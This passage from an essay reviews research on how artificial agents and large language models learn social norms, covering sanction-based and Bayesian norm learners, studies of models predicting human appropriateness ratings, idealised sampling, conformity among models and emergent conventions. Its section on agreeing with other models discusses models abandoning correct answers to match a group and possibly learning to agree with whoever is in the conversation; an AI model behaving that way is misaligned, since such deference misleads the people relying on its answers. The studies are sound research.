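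Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves earned less than agents with access to the full public record, but more than agents with no classifier. The agents did well only if their classifiers stopped learning partway through training. Otherwise, the group's returns rose quickly and then fell. This may be because once the agents have given up some behaviour, nobody punishes it, and the classifier stops recognising it as forbidden, but Vinitsky and colleagues could not confirm this. Malle and colleagues had already pointed out the related difficulty that a machine would learn least from well-behaved communities, because people there rarely express disapproval.

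Stopping the classifier's training also prevents it from adjusting if people's norms change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that robots may perpetuate norms that people have recently abandoned. For example, designers might train a robot on children's stories from 10 or 20 years ago that reflect outdated ideas about parenting.

### Agents that infer shared rules

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) designed agents that learn norms without punishment. Each agent starts with a list of 68 possible rules. Some prohibit an action, such as taking apples from another agent's territory. Others require one, such as a cleaner cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

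The agent assumes that everyone else knows the rules and usually keeps them while pursuing their own interests. For each rule, it works out how likely an observed action would be if the rule held, and updates its belief by Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the action with the rule ÷ probability without it)

The agent then follows the rules to which it assigns a high enough probability, because its designers built in a penalty for breaking them.

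Suppose a car on the fast road starts with even odds that a norm requires drivers to keep to 50. It assumes that 80% of drivers would keep to 50 if the norm existed, and 20% if it did not. The first driver it sees at 50 multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability of the norm to 80%. Each speeding driver divides the odds by four. After one driver at 50 and six going faster, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against the norm.

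This conclusion depends on the assumption that people mostly do what their norms require. If the car's model instead had 15% of drivers keeping to 50 with the norm and 5% without it, observing the same seven drivers would raise the probability of the norm from 50% to about 61%. A Bayesian learner can recognise a norm that most people break, but only if its designers have allowed for such low compliance.

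Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents live among apple trees beside a river, and apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. One rule required farmers to pay the cleaners in apples, but a farmer had to chase a moving cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, an agent learning the rules gave this one a probability of only about 0.4, as it often took the failures as a sign that there was no such rule.

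In this experiment, the learner watched three experienced agents. The table shows what it had learned after 300 steps, averaged over 13 runs per condition.

| Norms the others followed | Share of them that the learner found | Share of the learner's rules that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |

When there were five real norms, the learner typically found about four of them and adopted roughly nine rules that nobody was following. Some of these overlapped with real norms, because the learner evaluated each rule separately. Others came from circumstances that happened to hold in the environment. For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw agents move when it was that dirty and concluded that they must not. A child makes a similar mistake when they see no women in a profession and conclude that women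 are not allowed in it.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast the 300 steps their agents need with the millions needed by reinforcement learners. However, their agents start with a list of the possible rules and a reasonably accurate model of the environment and the other agents, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to learn from images what a berry was worth and what a zap did. Some of the difference in speed therefore comes from what the designers supplied. The Bayesian method also takes more computation at each step.

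Groups that followed all five norms collected more apples and had fewer dried-out fields than groups that followed none. Of the five, cleaning the river helped considerably, while limits on picking apples had little effect, perhaps because saving apples for later meant eating fewer now.

In another experiment, six agents lived for a limited time, and a newcomer who didn't know the norms replaced each one that died. The design resembles the way Jacobs and Campbell replaced subjects in the dark room. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations such as cleaning the river died out even when agents lived for 600. A newcomer could learn the prohibition from everyone but could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which rules to follow, so they sometimes abandoned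 a task halfway through.

Malle and colleagues expected the opposite, that prohibitions would be hard to learn by observation, because a person who complies with one usually does nothing visible. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents know that the others want apples, so an agent that walks past an apple gives them evidence of a rule against taking it.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put together three agents that started with no norms. Each tried following rules that it thought might exist, the others took this as evidence for those rules, and the group came to share a set of rules, many of them useless. The program gives each agent a reason to obey any rule that it thinks the others share, so the step from what is common to what one ought to do is built in. The experiment therefore shows how such agents can agree on a rule, but it can't explain why people feel bound by one.

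Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that adding sanctions to their model would give agents both evidence of a norm and a motive to comply. The first resembles informational influence and the second normative influence. An experimenter could vary the strength of each in the same agent, which Deutsch and Gerard could do only indirectly with people.

### Salience, activation and personal norms

The frequency of behaviour and the use of sanctions are easy to count, which probably helps explain why they are so prominent in these designs. Designers have made less use of salience. EMIL-A ranks its normative beliefs by salience, defined as how active a norm is in a group and context rather than whether someone is paying attention to it as she acts. *Punish and Voice* (2013) went further and modelled a game in which players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. The simulated players' willingness to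 contribute depended on both the norm's salience and their own interests, and the researchers compared their behaviour with that of people in a laboratory. A good match would make the explanation plausible, but a model without salience might fit the same behaviour.

Malle and colleagues argue that computers need salience too, because checking every rule before every action would quickly require an unmanageable number of comparisons. An agent therefore has to activate only the norms relevant to its situation. They describe two ways to do this. The agent could identify the context as a whole, such as a lecture, and then retrieve all the norms for lectures. Alternatively, separate features, such as a chair, a person speaking and somebody else's phone, could each activate their own norms.

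The first method fails badly if the agent misidentifies the context, because it then retrieves the wrong set of norms. The second is less fragile, but it could miss a norm that depends on a combination of features. For example, a car might have one norm for driving near children and another for driving in fog, but none for slowing down further when both are present.

This kind of activation is also much simpler than Schwartz's, which depends on whether a person accepts responsibility. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assign responsibility by making some agents cleaners.

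Personal norms are harder to find in these designs. An Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan agent has an internal reason to comply, but it multiplies the internal penalty for breaking a rule by the probability that the group has that rule. If the penalty is 10 and the probability is 0.9, the expected penalty is 9. If the others stop complying and the probability drops to 0.1, the expected penalty falls to 1. For a person with a strong personal norm, the penalty would stay near 10. An agent of this kind could not hold firmly to a rule that its group probably lacks, as a vegetarian in a town of cattle farmers does. A later version of EMIL-A can internalise norms and follow them automatically, though it can also go back to treating them as external demands.

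Designers can give an agent something like a personal norm by fixing a rule in advance. The agent would follow the rule whatever others did or approved of, but the engineers would be the ones who thought it right. Malle and colleagues recommended a hybrid, in which an agent starts with built-in legal, moral and social norms and then learns new ones from instruction, observation and people's reactions. For example, a car with a fixed maximum speed of 50 could still learn from other drivers when to let someone merge.

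Researchers are still trying to combine these abilities. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents a control system intended to let different kinds of robot recognise, act on and learn social norms while interacting with people. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) argues that artificial agents still fundamentally lack social and moral competence. His example is a voice assistant that doesn't know it should not tell him the weather while he is asleep. The assistant would need to recognise that he is asleep and know a rule so obvious that people seldom state it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply such knowledge by setting the probabilities an agent assigns to different norms before it has watched anyone.

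## Norms in large language models

A *large language model* is a program that learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Companies then usually train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. The information about norms that an agent can get from the model therefore depends mostly on what people write.

Large language models are trained on text that mixes what is common with what is right, and no labels show which sentences are evidence of a descriptive norm and which of an injunctive one. People record what they did in diaries and condemn what others did in letters to newspapers. Some sentences are ambiguous. A man who writes "I always stop for pedestrians" may be reporting a habit, flattering himself or telling other drivers how to behave. Most ordinary compliance also goes unrecorded, because few people bother to write that everyone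 in the library was quiet.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that models are more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in text. If so, a model could come to accept a statement because many people act on it, many recommend it, or a few write about it constantly. Further training on human ratings may then favour injunctive norms, since raters probably prefer answers that recommend good behaviour.

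### Predicting what people find appropriate

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) presented Delphi, an early attempt to teach a model norms. They trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from existing collections labelled by paid online workers. They called these judgements "descriptive", meaning that the judgements record what people think without claiming that people are right. But the judgements are mostly about approval, so they are evidence of an injunctive norm.

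*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response to Delphi, pointed out that the data contained several kinds of judgement. Delphi answered "It's bad" when asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" when asked about drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first answer is medical advice and the second reflects a religious rule, and neither shows what people in general approve of.

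Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings collected in 2023 from 555 Americans, who scored from 0 to 9 how appropriate an act was in a given situation, such as laughing at a job interview. There were 555 combinations of act and situation. Each person rated 50 of them, and each combination received about 40 ratings. The researchers asked each model five times to estimate the average rating for each combination, and compared its error with how far each person's own ratings were from the average.

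| Model | Average error | People with a larger error | The same, with the model's answers rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The rounded figures are fairer, because people could only answer in whole numbers, but the comparison still favours the models. A woman who doesn't mind people kissing at the cinema may rate it 8 while knowing that others object. Her rating counts as an error, although nobody asked her what others think. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that people are largely reporting a shared standard when they give their ratings.

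A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed most of this advantage by having 320 people estimate the averages for the same 555 combinations. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers even when estimating an average.

However, pooling people's estimates cancelled out many of their mistakes because people erred in different ways. Pooling the models' estimates helped little because the models made similar mistakes. Combining estimates from people and models worked best.

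In the 2025 results, for example, all four models overestimated how appropriate people find kissing at the cinema, by 1.5 to 3 points, and underestimated how appropriate they find mumbling there, by 2 to 3. Three also rated reading in church as far less appropriate than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films show more kissing in cinemas than real audiences would welcome, and that people took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture. These explanations are plausible but untested.

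An accurate average can also hide disagreement. An average of 4.5 could mean that everyone is lukewarm, or that half the population strongly approves and half strongly disapproves. It doesn't measure how many people perform the act, and a model that predicts ratings well may still give tactless advice. Aarhus University's *Naturalistic Measure of Social Norms Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes comparing the solutions that models and people give to social dilemmas in their own words.

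### The same norms in other countries

Americans write a great deal of the text that models learn from, so American norms are probably an easy case. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the ratings from 90 societies.

The models underestimated the measured differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. For each combination of act and situation, a model's estimates were correlated with the survey averages across societies, and these correlations averaged between .23 and .33, depending on the model. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over acts that some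 find vulgar.

A model can therefore predict ratings well within one country but miss the differences between countries. Nearly everyone agrees that some acts suit a park better than a library, and a model that has learned this will predict most of the variation in one country's ratings. It needs much more specific knowledge to tell whether Algerians or Saudis are more tolerant of a particular act. People in those two countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between their answers, whether the researchers prompted them in English or Arabic.

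The samples consisted mostly of students, but this does not appear to explain the models' poor results. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its average correlation with the students' own ratings was only .30.

When the researchers named no country, the models' answers were closest to the ones they gave for the United States in three cases and second closest in the fourth. But they were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. Someone who asks a model whether an act is appropriate without naming a place will therefore tend to get an answer close to the one it gives for the United States, which differs somewhat from what Americans say.

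### Averages, ideals and the first number that comes to mind

These studies cover only approval, so a model might still mix up what people do with what they ought to do, as people seem to when they judge what is "normal". In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues argue that when a model gives an example from a range of possibilities, its answer similarly moves away from the average and towards an ideal.

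*Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the work, describes experiments that asked GPT-4 for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. With the model's randomness turned off, the answers were 3.5, 2 and 2.5. The researchers then asked the same three questions about many other quantities, ten times each with some randomness. In 24 of 36 categories, the first number was on the ideal side of the average, a result that would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

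The individual answers make this result much less convincing.

| Category | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 |
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Percentage of students cheating in an exam | 67.3 | 0 | 3.35 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Parking tickets in a year | 2.05 | 0 | 5.5 |

The figure of 3.7 calories a day is not a plausible estimate of what people eat. In 32 of the 36 categories, the first number was between 2 and 6, so GPT-4 seems to have given a small number largely regardless of the question. For most of these categories, the ideal is also below the average, and often zero. A program that always answered 3 would have been on the ideal side in 26 categories, compared with 24 for GPT-4.

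A second experiment avoids this problem by inventing a hobby called "glubbing". The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, which averaged about 45. One version described glubbing as healthy and gave longer hours better grades, another described it as harmful and gave shorter hours better grades, and a control version had no grades. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in every version, but the first number it gave shifted significantly towards the hours with better grades. A habit of naming small numbers can't explain the upward shift when longer hours earned better grades.

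GPT-4 could separate what people do from what they should do when asked directly for an average, but mixed the two when asked for an example. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included doctors' advice to glub as much as possible, and a model may repeat whatever a prompt stresses. In the final paper, Sivaprasad and colleagues report the shift toward what people should do in many real domains, including public health.

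*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a general failure of sampling to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. A model may describe a spread of values correctly and still keep giving nearly the same answer when asked to draw from it. Its examples could therefore miss the average even if no ideal influenced them. This would not explain why the examples moved towards the better grades, but it means that a gap between average and example is, on its own, weak evidence of an ideal's influence.

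A stricter test is to compare a model's predictions with what people did. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) did this for the dictator game and found that the model mostly predicted more generosity than people showed. In one standard version, Americans gave 27% of the money, but the model predicted 42%. In a version where dictators could take up to $5, people on average took the equivalent of half their money, while the model predicted they would give away about a third. The model erred towards the ideal even when predicting behaviour. Current models may do better.

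It is also unclear where a model's ideals come from. The online summary *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) names the text a model is first trained on and later training on human ratings as possible sources, but the research has separated the two only coarsely. It also reports that prompts designed to remove the bias leave some of it in place.

### Agreeing with other models

Companies increasingly have several models work together, which raises Asch's question of whether a model will abandon a right answer because the others agree on a wrong one. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng and colleagues (2025) present BenchForm, a benchmark that measures this. They worry that such groups could be prone to groupthink, and warn that someone could misuse the benchmark to make the problem worse.

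Weng and colleagues chose problems to challenge the models, whereas Asch's subjects could see the right answer. Deferring to others on a hard problem may be sensible, as it perhaps was for Sherif's subjects in a dark room. Conformity is more clearly a fault when the model reliably answers the same question correctly alone.

A language model may show what looks like normative influence even when nobody is there to disapprove of it. If its training rewarded answers that people liked, it may have learned to agree with whoever is in the conversation, whether or not they are likely to be right. An experimenter could test for this by presenting the same wrong answers either as the opinions of other agents or as the readings of an instrument, a comparison that Deutsch and Gerard imagined but did not run. If the model follows the agents more than an equally reliable instrument, something other than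 informational influence is affecting it.

### Conventions that nobody planned

Models can also develop a shared practice without being given one to copy. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had models play the *naming game*, in which paired agents each pick a name from a list and are rewarded if the names match. Each agent sees a record of earlier choices and payoffs before picking again with a new partner. Populations of models, including Llama 3 70B, came to agree on a single name.

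The choice was often far from arbitrary. With all 26 letters available, the agents favoured "A" before they had played the game, and the populations settled on it. With only two names available, the populations chose "M" over "Q", "X" over "Y" and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs of each pair. They chose "F" over "J" in 24 of 40 runs, which the researchers also count as a collective bias, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

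Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents that always used a different name, much as Jacobs and Campbell planted confederates in the dark room. Such a minority can overturn an established convention once it reaches a critical mass. The minority needed is presumably smaller when it promotes a name the models already favour, so there is little reason to expect the same threshold for every model and convention.

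The agreed name is a descriptive norm and, in Bicchieri's terms, a convention, since each agent does best by choosing what the others choose. It isn't an injunctive norm, because when an agent picks the wrong name, both it and its partner lose points, and neither has decided to punish the other. To test for an injunctive norm, an experimenter would have to let the agents express disapproval and see whether they directed it at those who used the wrong name.

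Language models can judge whether people cooperate appropriately when asked. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* gave 21 models 43,200 prompts in which one person either helped or refused to help another. The models had to say whether this earned the first person a good or bad reputation, given the reputation of the second. All but one, Llama 2 7B, approved of helping people in good standing and disapproved of refusing them. However, such a judgement becomes a sanction only if the person judged, or somebody who deals with that person, learns of it.

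### A theory of appropriateness

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, explain people as if each had a language model in their brain, whereas the work above applies psychological terms to models. On their theory, people usually act by completing a pattern. A guest at a funeral, for example, speaks quietly because that is what someone like her does in a place like that, not because she has calculated the benefits.

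The theory defines its terms in three stages:

1. A *convention* is a behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, rather than because it works better than the alternatives.
2. A *sanction* is anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval.
3. A behaviour is *normative* if there is a convention, shared across a whole society, of approving of it or of disapproving of the alternative.

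Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to convention with a thought experiment in which someone edits a person's memories. Suppose Daniel remembers many people answering the telephone with "hello", and we change a fraction *f* of those memories to "ahoy". He is sensitive to convention if he becomes more likely to say "ahoy" as *f* increases, and more likely to say "ahoy" than "hello" when *f* reaches 1. Experimenters can't edit a person's memories this way, but they can run the test on a language model by changing the examples in its prompt.

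Their definition of a convention is narrower than that of a descriptive norm, because it excludes behaviour that people copy mainly because it works best. Their definition of a norm is close to that of an injunctive norm, but it requires people to express approval or disapproval as well as feel it. By these definitions, the agents in the naming game have a convention but not a norm.

Sanctions also work differently here than in agents that learn from punishment. If a woman tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister never hears of it. Disapproval changes behaviour by adding to what people know, even when the offender suffers no penalty.

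*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) restates the theory as a rival to rational-choice theories, in which people choose whatever gives them the most utility. The paper distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules and must attend to, from implicit norms, which work automatically, such as how close to stand to a stranger. Focus theory seems to fit explicit norms better, because it also treats attention as necessary.

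### Whether the theory explains too much

Leibo and colleagues don't deny that people respond to incentives. They claim that completing patterns can explain the same behaviour more simply, because a researcher no longer has to decide in advance what people want.

I'm not persuaded that the theory of appropriateness is simple. Krupka and Weber's model only weighs money against appropriateness, and it made predictions they could test. The theory of appropriateness replaces this trade-off with a network that has learned a whole culture, including the norms the theory is supposed to explain. Leibo and colleagues accept that their approach explains less about how culture began.

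Leibo and colleagues' theory can also accommodate almost any result. When Franzen and Mader paid people for correct answers, conformity fell. One could explain this by saying that the payment changed the context and so the pattern, but the same explanation would have worked if conformity had risen. Darley and Latané made the same criticism of norms of helping. Leibo and colleagues offer two testable conjectures, that populations tend to keep their norms and that newcomers adopt them. In Jacobs and Campbell's groups, the inflated estimates declined as newcomers replaced older members. Those groups had no sanctions, so the result doesn't refute a conjecture about norms, but it suggests that precedent loses some of its influence when it conflicts with what people see.

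Personal norms are also hard to explain as pattern completion. A vegetarian in a town of cattle farmers could be completing a pattern she learned elsewhere, such as "people like me don't eat meat". That describes what she does but doesn't explain why she would feel guilty if she ate a steak in secret.

The theory's practical side is more appealing. Leibo and colleagues argue that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should follow different standards, and that people can live together without sharing the same values. They therefore prefer to judge a system by whether it behaves appropriately in its setting rather than by whether its goals match somebody's intentions. They acknowledge that shared standards can also stabilise bad behaviour, and a system that always did what its community approved of would go along with that behaviour.

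The norms people apply to one another may not be the right ones for a machine to follow. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator game and the ultimatum game, in which a second player can reject the first player's offer. People held different norms for a human player and for a language model playing on somebody's behalf, although they did not object to a model that enforced fairness as the second player. A model could therefore predict perfectly what people think of one another's conduct and still misjudge what they expect of a model.
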